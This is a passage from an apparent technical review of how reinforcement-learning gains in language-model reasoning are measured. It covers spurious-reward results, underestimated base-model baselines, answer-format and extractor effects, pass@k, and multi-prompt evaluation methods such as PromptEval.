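The two effects also overlap. With the template on, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered only 20.2% of the shortened problems correctly, so some of the template's damage on MATH-500 may reflect lost recall rather than lost reasoning. The template also closes the user's message, which makes the model less likely to finish the question. Still, the template seems to hurt the base model on unseen questions too. On LiveMathBench, averaged over 16 attempts per problem, the base model scored 9.5% without the template and 5.8% with it, while the instruct version scored 10.9% without it and 11.2% with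 it. This is a rough check because the test has only 100 problems.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps to test whether false rewards work without contamination. They gave partial credit for close answers because the correct answers often have many decimals. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems of five and ten steps. Correct rewards steadily improved the model beyond the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable improvement, and rewards that favoured wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

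They take this as evidence that the random-reward gains on MATH-500 come from memory. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this by comparing results on the completion test before and after training with false rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got better at completing the test problems, Qwen3-8B showed a weaker effect, and Llama and OLMo models did not improve significantly.

### Seven papers and a response

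Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) raised the problem of low baselines more generally that May, in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. They examined seven widely shared papers, including one on training with a single example, three that reward a model for its own confidence, and *Spurious Rewards*. For each, they compared the reported starting score with Qwen's official figure or with the standardised retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most papers had reported starting scores well below these. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the properly measured base model.

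Besides the template, the essay lists wrong answer formats, poor answer parsing, unsuitable sampling temperatures, short output limits and a lack of worked examples as likely causes. Chandak and colleagues concede that it isn't entirely fair to compare a trained model without examples to a base model that had them. But they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

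The table shows how a higher starting score changes the results on MATH-500. The first four rows use the gains in *Spurious Rewards*, whose starting score was about 49%, and the 64.3% starting score that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the same model. The last row uses the one-example paper's scores and Liu and colleagues' score without a template. The one-example paper's scores come from *Do Recent LLM-RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the essay by Baobao Algorithm Notes.

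| Model and training | Reported start | After training | Higher start | Reported gain | Gain from higher start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, random rewards | 49% | 70% | 64% | +21 | +6 |
| 7B, rewards for incorrect answers | 49% | 73% | 64% | +24 | +9 |
| 7B, rewards for the majority answer | 49% | 76% | 64% | +27 | +12 |
| 7B, rewards for correct answers | 49% | 78% | 64% | +29 | +14 |
| 1.5B, one training example | 36% | 74% | 62% | +38 | +12 |

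The baseline matters most for the best-known claim in *Spurious Rewards*, that random rewards nearly match correct ones. Random rewards produce about three quarters of the gain from correct rewards if the model starts at 49%, but less than half if it starts at 64%. If the baseline is the 72.2% that Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured without a template, the model trained with random rewards scores slightly below it and the model trained with correct rewards scores about 6 points above it. The difference between the two trained models is nearly 8 points whichever baseline is used, so it is the more reliable result.

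Both these recalculated gains and the essay mix scores from different evaluation setups. A better setup might also have raised the trained models' scores, which would restore some of the gain. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, removing the template raised the Qwen instruct models' scores by no more than 1.4 points, which suggests that the increase would be small. But instruct models have had much more training than a model given a short run of reinforcement learning. Settling the question would require retesting each base model and its trained version with the same set of prompts.

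Baobao Algorithm Notes also criticizes several of the papers for using very low sampling temperatures. This seems a poor explanation for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's low baseline scores, because Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured 72.2% when the model always chose the most likely token and 68.5% when it sampled at a temperature of 0.7. The criticism may be fairer for Qwen3, whose documentation advises against a temperature of zero.

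In June 2025 the Spurious Rewards team published a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*. The team agreed that papers report different baselines because they use different prompts, and reported that its own findings held with several prompts. Without any training, filling the prompt with lorem ipsum placeholder text raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. This gain was almost as large as the gain from training on random rewards, and the score was higher than with the prompt that Hochlehnert and colleagues had used. Adding a sentence that told the model to solve the problem in Python raised the score by 15.0 points.

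This makes it harder to call the 49% baseline an error. It is close to the 50.6% that two other groups measured with Qwen's own template, which is an obvious choice for an evaluator. No sensible standard would have required the team to use placeholder text instead. Shao and colleagues also presented their result as a reason for caution about claims of improvement, and never argued that random rewards teach mathematics. The version of *Spurious Rewards* at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, stresses that the effect depends strongly on the model. Shao's team and its critics agree that much of the gain came from ability the base model already had. The criticism applies more strongly to papers that presented similar gains as evidence for a new training method.

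### When the surprising results hold

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, doubt that contamination is the main explanation. They propose that random rewards and single-example training work when the model is already good at the task, whether or not it has seen the test. They measure this by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem with c correct answers among n attempts, the estimate is

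pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A model that is right in 4 of 16 attempts has a pass@1 of 25% but a pass@8 of 96%. It can solve the problem, though it usually doesn't.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different rewards. "Operation" is a set of puzzles that use newly defined operations. Both models can often solve these puzzles within a few attempts. Neither model could complete any of them from partial text, so contamination is unlikely. SynLogic is a set of logic puzzles that are very hard for both models.

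| Model and test | Before training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5% | 10.2% | 42.6% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |

Random rewards helped both models on Operation, which counts against contamination as the only cause. They mostly failed on tasks the models were bad at, although Qwen's 8.7-point rise on SynLogic is a partial exception. Training on a single example had a similar effect, bringing Qwen to 65.2% on MATH-500 but leaving it at 0.8% on SynLogic.

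The template problem may affect this study as well. Its starting score of 40.8% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 is close to the 40.0% that Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured with the official template, and far below the 67.6% they measured without it. Against a 67.6% baseline, training with correct rewards would have shown a gain of about 3 points, and training with random rewards a loss of 10. The evaluation setups differ, so these figures are only indicative. But one would expect a capable model with an unsuitable prompt to have a high pass@k and a low score on single attempts, so "already good at the task" and "badly prompted at the start" may partly describe the same condition.

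The SynLogic results are the paper's best evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make up for a bad prompt. Qwen scored only 1.5% when it was rewarded just for using the right format, so learning the format can't explain its score of 42.6%. Llama also improved, from 0.8% to 21.0%, so the gain isn't unique to Qwen.

### Beyond Qwen and mathematics

Most of the evidence for underestimated baselines comes from one family of base models, Qwen, with at most 8 billion parameters and tested on mathematics. Other families can perform worse without a template. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the Llama-3.1-8B base model scored 1.6% on MATH-500 without one, and Liu and colleagues found that Llama and DeepSeek base models needed one to answer reliably. An evaluator who removed the template for every model because Qwen does better without it would give those models unfairly low baselines.

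In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared reported scores with reruns that used the same answer checker, output budget and dataset versions. Several well-known gains shrank or disappeared. Changes in prompt templates and dataset versions moved accuracy by several points, as did unequal numbers of attempts, for example when researchers averaged 64 attempts for their own model and far fewer for the base model. Tu and colleagues still consider RLVR effective for tasks with checkable answers, but they object to treating the full reported gain as an improvement in reasoning.

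### Can anyone score a base model fairly?

In *Position*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue that testing base models for reasoning has a more basic problem than the choice of prompt. A base model learns to produce likely text, so any correct answers it gives are a by-product. They compare this to taking a medical classifier trained to tell benign tumours from malignant ones and testing it on guessing a patient's sex. Poor guesses would reveal little about how well such classifiers could do if trained for that task.

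Chan and colleagues argue that a model imitating good pretraining data may not always try to be correct. Most of that data is correct reasoning, but good textbooks also contain deliberate mistakes. After "Question" and "Answer", a likely continuation might be a wrong option followed by an explanation of the error. SFT removes this ambiguity because the text after the assistant's marker is always meant to be a successful response.

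The argument is stronger for low scores than for high ones. A base model that fails a test may be unable to solve the problems or may be writing some other kind of document, and the score alone doesn't show which. But when Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves 69% of MATH-500 from bare questions, the reason it does so doesn't matter for judging a training method, because anyone can get that 69% without the training. Qwen2.5-Math is also hard to classify as strictly base or post-trained if its pretraining really did include joined questions and answers.

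A fair baseline for a training method is the best score the model reaches before that training with a reasonable amount of prompting. But an evaluator who tries dozens of prompts on the test questions and keeps the best one will overstate the baseline, since some prompts will score well by luck. The evaluator can avoid this by using a separate set of questions to choose the prompts for both the base model and the trained model.

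## How much of a post-training gain is a learned answer format?

Training can raise a model's score without improving its answers, by teaching it to write them in the format the scorer extracts. A better prompt can also raise a base model's score, without any training. Math scorers usually extract the final answer from `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around it. An extractor that reads only boxes gives no credit for "the answer is 12", and no extractor can credit a reply that runs out of tokens before stating an answer. Training can fix both failures, but a results table doesn't distinguish the resulting gains from better mathematics.

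### Rewarding the format alone

Researchers can estimate how much of a gain comes from learning the answer format by training a model with a reward that ignores whether its answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for any reply that contained a non-empty answer box. After 300 training steps, its MATH-500 score had risen 13.8 points from 49.4%, which was 47% of the 29.1-point gain from rewarding correct answers. The proportion depends on when one measures it, and at step 150 it was 76% (22.0 of 28.8 points).

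During 150 steps of training with the format reward, the share of replies containing Python code also rose from 65% to 93%. The model had no way to run the code, so it invented the output. Even so, before training, replies with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. When Shao and colleagues gave the format reward only to replies without Python, the gain disappeared. Replies with code may have reached a boxed answer more often, in which case the format reward also favoured writing code, the more accurate method.

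The same reward can lower a model's score if it strengthens a bad habit. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a model from a different family, wrote Python in 98% of its replies and did worse when it used Python. The format reward lowered its score, but a version of the reward that excluded Python raised it by 8.9 points.

*Spurious Rewards* also proposes a mechanism for the gains from random rewards. The training algorithm limits how far each update can change the model, and Shao and colleagues argue that this limit favours whatever the model already does often. Gupta and Joshi consider this explanation unsettled, partly because other researchers have calculated that the bias is too small to matter. A format reward is easier to understand because it gives real information about one feature of the reply.

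Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, the source of the one-example result in the previous section. The model received a format reward whenever the answer checker could find a final answer, even if that answer was wrong.

| Training | MATH-500 | Average of six mathematics tests |
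|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| One problem, format reward | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| One problem, correct-answer reward | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| 1,209 problems, format reward | 65.0% | 28.7% |
| 1,209 problems, correct-answer reward | 73.6% | 35.9% |

On MATH-500, the format reward alone produced nearly 80% of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The proportion was lower on harder tests. With 1,209 training problems, it was 39% on the university-level problems of Minerva Math and 15% on AIME 2024. The AIME figure is rough because the test has only 30 problems.

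Wang and colleagues tested whether the ordinary scorer was missing correct answers that the base model wrote outside the box. They used another language model to search for the correct answer anywhere in each MATH-500 reply. It found one in 35.8% of the replies, almost the same as the 36.0% that the ordinary scorer marked correct, so a better extractor would not have found many more correct answers.

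More likely, the model often failed to finish its replies. Up to about 40% of its MATH-500 replies ended in repetition, compared with about 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A model that repeats itself until it reaches the token limit may never state an answer. Rewarding any answer, right or wrong, teaches it to finish, and many of the answers it then gives are right. Even 20 steps of training with no reward, only a term that encourages varied output, raised the score to 63.4%. Wang and colleagues suspect that this gain has the same cause.

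### Scoring the same outputs twice

On multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, extractors miss many more of the answers that the base model states. Developers often cite gains on benchmarks of this kind as evidence that mathematical training improves reasoning in general. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of such a gain comes from the extractor.

The method needs only the saved outputs of a base model and of the model that reinforcement learning produced from it. Lyu scored them once with a "harness extractor" copied from public code, and again with a "fixed extractor" that accepts an answer either in a box or in the text. Four quantities follow:

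- reported gain = trained model's score − base model's score, with the harness extractor
- fixed-extractor gain = trained model's score − base model's score, with the fixed extractor
- format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain
- format share = format gain ÷ reported gain

Each extractor applies the same rules to both models, but the fixed one finds answers in more places. It accepts a letter in a box, after phrases such as "the answer is", or on a line of its own. If it finds no answer, the question counts as wrong.

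On an ARC-Challenge question about a girl's average running speed, the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ended its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model, from the public release SimpleRL-Zoo, put the letter B in a box. Both answers are right, but an extractor that reads only boxes marks only the trained model correct. Over 500 ARC-Challenge questions, that extractor gave a reported gain of 30.6 points, while the fixed extractor gave 9.8. The format gain was therefore 20.8 points, and the format share was 20.8/30.6 = 68%.

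The sign of the gain also depended on the extractor. All the rows below come from the same saved replies:

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | A box, then set phrases in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | A box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line that starts with "Answer:" | −1.8 |

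The last result arose because the prompt asked for a box, not an "Answer:" line. The gain of 1.0 is more revealing. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's replies and 7 of the trained model's. Qwen2.5-Math's extractor found the right letter in 43 of those 56, mostly where the model had written out a whole option on its own line. So even 9.8 points is too high. Independent readers scored both models at 90.0% on 80 of these questions, which suggests that training improved the answers on this benchmark little or not at all.

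### The 82% and its limits

Lyu repeated the comparison across seven pairs of base and trained models, then kept the cases where the reported gain was clearly positive and the fixed extractor worked about equally well on both models' outputs. This left 46 comparisons, from four 7B pairs on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. The average reported gain was 22.5 points and the average fixed-extractor gain was 4.0. The format gains total 849.2 points and the reported gains 1,032.8, which gives a format share of 82% (95% interval 77.4% to 87.2%).

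That interval accounts only for chance variation in which questions were on the test. The 46 comparisons are also far from independent, because several extractors scored the same replies and all four trained models came from one research group. Leaving out any one pair changes the result by at most about 3 points. Including every comparison with a nonzero reported gain lowers the share to 75%.

The format gain arises because the trained models box their answers more often than the base models do. Among replies with an answer the fixed extractor could read, and where neither model had run out of tokens, the base models boxed 34.7% of their answers and the trained models 81.9%. Asking for a box in the prompt reduced the format share only from 86% to 79%. But on MATH-500 and GSM8K, both groups boxed at least 96% of their readable answers, and extractors that read only boxes showed almost no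 format gain. On mathematics, these base models mostly either box an answer or give none, which agrees with the check by Wang and colleagues.

Other training runs may behave differently, even on mathematics. Lyu cites Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), who found that most of the gain under a strict scorer in their runs came from the strict score catching up with a lenient one.

Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so the result needed an outside check. Two language models read 2,720 of the replies, with the source model and the correct answer hidden, and a third settled their disagreements. Their readings put the format share at 77% (interval 69.6% to 84.9%). The readings matched the fixed extractor's on 98.6% of the replies in which it had found a letter. The readers also found answers in some replies where the extractor had found none, and those answers were right more often for the trained models.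 The sample is too small to tell whether 77% and 82% differ, and no person has checked the readings.

The choice of harness extractor matters more than either of these checks. The format share was about 84% for the two extractors that read only boxed answers, but 56% for Qwen2.5-Math's, which also reads the text outside the box. Nearly all the gain behind the 82% figure was measured with extractors that check for a boxed answer first. A test that compares the probabilities of the answer options doesn't extract an answer, so it can't produce this kind of format gain.

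The result was also very different for a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, and DAPO, which another team trained from it. The format share was 2.1%, with an interval of −18.5% to 19.9%. The base model used a box nearly every time the prompt asked for one, and the trained model rarely used one unasked. The two models therefore differed little in where they put their answers, which left few chances for extraction errors. Lyu had said in advance that a share below 40% for this pair would limit the finding to models of 7B and below. One pair can't show whether size, the training recipe or the base model caused the different result.

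Lyu also warns that the study did not break down any published gain. Lyu supplied the prompts and chose to use box-first extractors on these benchmarks. The SimpleRL-Zoo team used a different prompt and a script based on Qwen2.5-Math's code, which reads letters in the text. It would therefore be wrong to subtract 82% from that team's published gains, or from anyone else's. The same kind of error is still possible elsewhere, because at least 13 of 17 comparable results in recent releases came from extracting answers from generated text.

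A low format share doesn't show that the trained model reasons better, either. In a pilot study on MMLU, Lyu used a different prompt, and the share for one pair fell to 31%. The base model stated a readable answer in 54.8% of its replies, and the trained model in 75.8%. When they answered, they were almost equally accurate, at 55.8% and 56.7%. Their overall scores were therefore 30.6% and 43.0%, and the fixed-extractor gain of 12.4 points came almost entirely from answering more often. Under the format share measure, those points count as better answers, because the base model's replies contained no answer to misread.

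### Controlling the prompt

Other studies control the prompt as well as the scoring. *Reachability Is Not Realization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training lets a model solve new questions or only makes it more likely to produce answers it could already find. It calls a question "realized" if the model's normal output is correct, and "reachable" if at least one of many attempts is correct. The table gives the results on 300 problems from the DART-Math mathematics dataset, with 200 attempts per problem.

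| Model | Realized before → after | Reachable before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, then DAPO | 55.0% → 69.7% | 96.0% → 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then SimpleRL-Zero | 68.3% → 80.3% | 94.0% → 93.3% |

In both cases the normal score rose while the number of reachable questions stayed flat or fell. The trained models newly got right only questions that the base model had solved in at least one of its 200 attempts. The same was true on GSM8K.

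Either more reliable reasoning or a learned format could produce this pattern. Suppose a model finishes only 10% of its replies and is right in 60% of those. It succeeds in 6% of attempts, so at least one of 200 attempts is almost certain to be right (1 − 0.94²⁰⁰ is above 99.99%). If training teaches it only to finish every reply, its normal score rises from 6% to 60% and its reachable score hardly changes.

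Li and colleagues therefore tested the prompt separately. They took questions the base model could answer but had missed in its normal output, and counted how many the trained model got right, first with its native prompt and then with the base model's prompt.

| Test | Questions | Right with native prompt | Right with base model's prompt | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 125 | 46.4% | 19.2% | 41.4% |
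| DART-Math | 85 | 28.2% | 14.1% | 50.0% |

The last column is the ratio of the two before it, so on GSM8K it is 19.2/46.4. It gives the share of the improvement that remains without the native prompt, not the share that comes from format, and it covers only questions the base model had missed. It leaves out questions that the base model got right and the trained model got wrong, so it isn't a share of the net gain.

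We can't attribute all of the missing 50% to 59% to inflated scores either, because the base model's prompt may hide ability in the trained model, just as a chat template can hide ability in a base model. The counts are also small. The DART-Math figure compares 12 correct answers with 24. Still, the trained model solved some of these questions with the base model's prompt, so something besides its familiarity with one prompt must have changed.

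Chilaka, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Pass@k Is Not a Property of a Model*, also controlled the prompt format given to each model, and Lyu reports that part of the gain remained. As their title implies, pass@k depends on the prompt and the sampling settings as well as the model. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) confirms the effect of sampling settings. More random sampling raised a trained model's pass@k at large k, so two labs using different sampling settings could reach different estimates of the same model's limits.

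Pass@k has been central to a dispute about what reinforcement learning adds. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used it to look for the limits of a model's ability. They found that trained models beat their base models when given few attempts but fell behind when given many, and concluded that current training adds no fundamentally new reasoning. The cross-domain study found an exception on AIME, where its 32B trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts.

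### Letting every model practise

Another way to remove the effect of format is to let every model practise the task before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) does this in two stages. First, the model trains by reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer. Then it trains on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers. It attempts each question 32 times and is rewarded for attempts that match the most common answer.

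In the original papers, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than their base model. After all the models received practice training, that lead nearly disappeared, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned versions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a much stronger model's written reasoning, kept a consistent lead.

The 27-point difference was partly a baseline problem. The scores came from different papers, and the base model's score came from Liu and colleagues, whose experiments showed how much the template can lower it. But practice also had a large effect on the version of Llama-3.2-3B that Liu and colleagues had trained on questions and answers joined together.

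| Version of Llama-3.2-3B | MATH-500, reported | MATH-500, after practice | OlympiadBench, reported | OlympiadBench, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.6% | 40.5% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 46.3% | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| *Gain* | *+49.4* | *+5.8* | *+14.6* | *+2.9* |

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. Some of their evidence supports this. In a test of medical diagnosis, Gemma-3-1B scored 21.9%, worse than guessing, and practice raised its score to 42.3%. One would expect this if the model knew some medicine but didn't understand what the test required. Wang and Heckel also trained several models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so the models hadn't just memorised answers to the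 practice questions.

However, that check can't separate format from ability, since better reasoning would also carry over to new questions. The practice also involves a lot of training. For the mathematics tests, the second stage had 300 steps with four questions each, for a total of 38,400 attempts. It also rewards the majority answer, which in *Spurious Rewards* worked nearly as well on Qwen2.5-Math-7B as rewarding correct answers. After such practice, the "base model" has itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so it isn't surprising that it catches up with the others.

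Comparing the two stages suggests the same thing. On MATH-500, the second stage alone helped Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B more than the single labelled example did, although one example should be enough to show the expected format. On the medical test, the second stage failed without the first. A Qwen model answered "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time because it was rewarded for agreement alone. SFT isn't a neutral way to teach format either. With 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, the resulting MATH-500 scores differed by more than 16 points.

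The format-reward experiments give a better estimate of what format alone explains, because that reward never directly favours correct answers. Wang and colleagues found that format training narrowed the gap between the base model and the model trained on 1,209 problems from 37.6 points to 8.6 on MATH-500, and from 18.3 to 7.2 on average. By this estimate, format explains most of the gap on MATH-500, the easier test, and a smaller share on harder tests. Even this may overstate the role of format, since Shao and colleagues showed that a format reward can also change how a model reasons.

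The lead that DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept is good evidence of added ability, especially since the test limited replies to 3,072 tokens, a disadvantage for a model that writes long reasoning. Li and colleagues found something similar in a series of OLMo models. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the normal score from 12.7% to 25.3% but lowered the share of reachable questions from 74.0% to 60.7%. A version with SFT on written reasoning raised the normal score to 62.0% and the share of reachable questions to 82.0%.

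### Is a readable answer a real improvement?

Many developers would object to subtracting the gains that come from format. A person who asks a question usually gets one reply, not 200. If that reply trails off into repetition, the model has failed, even if it would have succeeded on another attempt. Software that reads the reply also needs the answer in the agreed place. In the ARC-Challenge example, the prompt asked for a letter in a box, so the base model also failed to follow an instruction. On this view, the strict score measures what users get, while the lenient score includes answers they would get only from a model that followed instructions better.

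The results from Li and colleagues strengthen this objection. On 150 GSM8K problems, Llama-3.1-8B's normal output was right 13.3% of the time, while at least one of eight attempts was right on 44.7% of the problems. But a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which attempt is right, and taking the most common of the eight answers gave only 18.7%. It is therefore very valuable to get a model to normally give the right answers it could already find in some attempts, and Li and colleagues call this meaningful progress. A user who can check answers automatically, such as by running tests on a program, might still do better with a base model if it finds more correct answers across its attempts.

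The objection is convincing for replies that never reach an answer, but weaker for answers the extractor missed. A person reading "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" doesn't need the answer in a box. A developer whose software does need the box could fix the problem more easily by writing a better extractor than by using reinforcement learning. The objection also doesn't support the conclusion developers usually draw from gains outside mathematics, that the model reasons better about science or law.

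Prompting can also provide some of the same reliability. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu recommend comparing reinforcement learning with a worked example in the prompt, and Wang and colleagues did so using the same problem for both. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding the worked example to the prompt raised the average over six tests from 22.4% to 37.4%, and training on the problem raised it to 40.2%. Four standard examples from Qwen's evaluation code gave only 21.7%, so the choice of example mattered far more than the choice between prompting and training. Training had a clearer advantage for the 1.5B model, which averaged 25.5% with the worked example and 35.0% after training.

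## How can one score cover many formats?

A single prompt gives only one of the many scores a model could have received, as the choice of worked example for Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed. An evaluator can run several formats, treat them as a random sample from a larger population of formats, and estimate how the model would score across that population.

### Which number to report

Suppose a model scores 70% in nine formats and 0% in a tenth, where it never produces a readable answer. The table lists what an evaluator could report.

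| Quantity | Question it answers | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | How well does the model do in a format picked at random? | 63% |
| Median | How well does it do in a typical format? | 70% |
| 5% quantile, which about 5% of formats fall to or below | How badly does it do for people who prompt poorly? | 0% |
| Worst score | How low did it fall in the formats tested? | 0% |
| 95% quantile | What could a skilled prompt writer get from it? | 70% |
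| Best score | What ability did some tested format bring out? | 70% |
| Spread | How far apart are the best and worst formats? | 70 points |

The interpretations of the quantiles come from Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*. Mizrahi and colleagues likewise choose the score according to who will use it. They recommend that a developer building one fixed prompt into a product compare models by their best scores, and that a lab presenting a new model report the average. The two scores can differ widely. On a task that asks for rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place with best scores of 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15%.

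Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score for platforms that need both qualities:

combined = best × (1 − (best − average))

Falcon gets 0.74 × 0.43 = 0.32. A model that scored 50% in every format would get 0.50, although its best score is much lower than Falcon's. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, adopted the combined score alongside the best and the average. The formula's weighting is a matter of taste, so the two components are more informative than the combined score.

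The best and worst scores, like the spread, depend on how many formats the evaluator tried. If scores across formats follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 10 formats will be about 4.6 points above the mean, and the best of 100 about 7.5. The 95% quantile stays 4.9 points above the mean regardless of the number of formats. Some of the best format's lead also comes from luck with the particular questions, so Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the chosen prompt on new questions.

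The argument for reporting the worst score is that users don't choose their wording with a benchmark in mind. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) found a 45-point gap between the best and worst wordings for Llama-2-70B-chat, whose worst score was 9.4%, and no reliable way to identify the worst wording in advance. Untested formats may still score lower than the worst one in a sample. With 59 randomly chosen formats, though, one can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the formats they were drawn from score no lower than the worst of the 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

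### PromptEval: estimating the scores from a few answers

Running 100 formats on all of MMLU takes about 1.4 million answers per model. PromptEval, a method from Polo and colleagues, collects a small fraction of these answers and estimates the rest. It estimates the whole distribution of scores across formats, whereas FormatSpread searches for the highest and lowest scores.

1. Fix a pool of formats and a set of questions, and imagine a grid with a row for each format and a column for each question. Each cell is 1 if the model answers that question correctly in that format and 0 if it doesn't.
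2. Pick cells to run. At each step, take one of the formats with the fewest answers so far and pair it with one of the least-used questions. This continues until the budget runs out.
3. Fit a statistical model to the results. It gives each format i an ease θᵢ and each question j a difficulty βⱼ, and sets the probability of a correct answer to 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))). A format with ease 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2.
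4. Estimate each format's score by adding its observed correct answers to the predicted probabilities for the questions it skipped, then dividing by the number of questions.
5. Sort the estimated scores and read off the median or any other quantile.

The model in step 3 comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare pupils who sat different questions. It is needed because 200 answers spread over 100 formats leave only two answers per format, so simple averaging would give every format a score of 0%, 50% or 100%. Even a format's ease value, θᵢ, is hard to estimate from two answers. Better versions of PromptEval therefore calculate θᵢ from the prompt's text, using features such as colons and dashes or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning), so that answers from one format also improve the estimates for similar formats.

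Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on full grids for 15 open models, 100 formats and each of MMLU's 57 subjects, as well as on Mizrahi and colleagues' data. On MMLU, 200 answers per subject, or 0.88% of the grid, were enough to estimate the median accurately, but extreme quantiles needed more. With as many answers as two ordinary single-prompt runs produce, PromptEval accurately estimated quantiles across all 100 formats. Its advantage over simple averaging was smaller when the pool had only 20 formats.

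Polo and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true distribution as the grid grows, provided the statistical model is correct. That is doubtful, because the model assumes that an easier format helps on every question, whereas Sadrieh measured interactions between templates and questions. These interactions partly cancel out over many questions, which may be why PromptEval still did well on real data.

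The full grids also show when testing many formats is most useful. Across all of MMLU, scores changed relatively little, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within single subjects, most models had an average spread of around 10 points, and the best templates differed between models. Using several formats therefore matters much more for a narrow test, or for comparing models with similar scores, than for a broad test of very unequal models.

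### How many formats are enough?

PromptEval takes the pool as given and needs answers that count as right or wrong, though Polo and colleagues suggest a cutoff for graded scores. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *RELIABLEEVAL*, drop both requirements and ask how many randomly chosen formats an evaluator must run. Their recipe is:

1. Choose a tolerated error and a confidence level. They use 1 point and 90%.
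2. Define the population of formats by listing what may vary, such as the instruction's wording or the labels on the options.
3. Run one cheap reference model in many formats (they use 100) and treat its average as the truth. Draw random subsets of each size, and find the smallest size at which the subset's average is almost always within the tolerated error.
4. Run every model in that many random formats, and report the distribution of scores.

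The table gives their results for five models, with the standard deviation across formats in parentheses, calculated from the published variances.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 47% (1.7) | 43% (1.4) | 86% (1.0) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43% (2.0) | 37% (7.0) | 86% (under 1) |
| GPT-4o | 41% (3.0) | 47% (1.7) | 85% (under 1) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% (3.2) | 27% (1.0) | 79% (1.4) |
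| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% (7.1) | 37% (1.4) | 75% (5.6) |

Under a normal approximation, an evaluator needs about (1.645 × standard deviation)² formats to get an average within 1 point with 90% confidence. The number varies by model, and on GPQA Diamond it is 8 for Grok-3, 27 for Llama and nearly 140 for DeepSeek-V3.

Some of this variation isn't due to format. On SimpleQA, each "format" also used a new sample of 1,000 questions from about 4,000, which alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 points. Format may have had almost no effect there on any model except Claude. The recipe also requires the variance to be accurate only to within 0.01, while the largest variance in the table is 0.0051, so it ensures little beyond a good estimate of the mean.

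The method reduces the number of formats to test but still runs every question in each one. The reference runs with Llama-3.3-70B cost $420, and the other commercial services charged $60 to $100 per model. A smaller reference model may be enough, since Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many formats as the 70B Llama model and so gave a safe overestimate.

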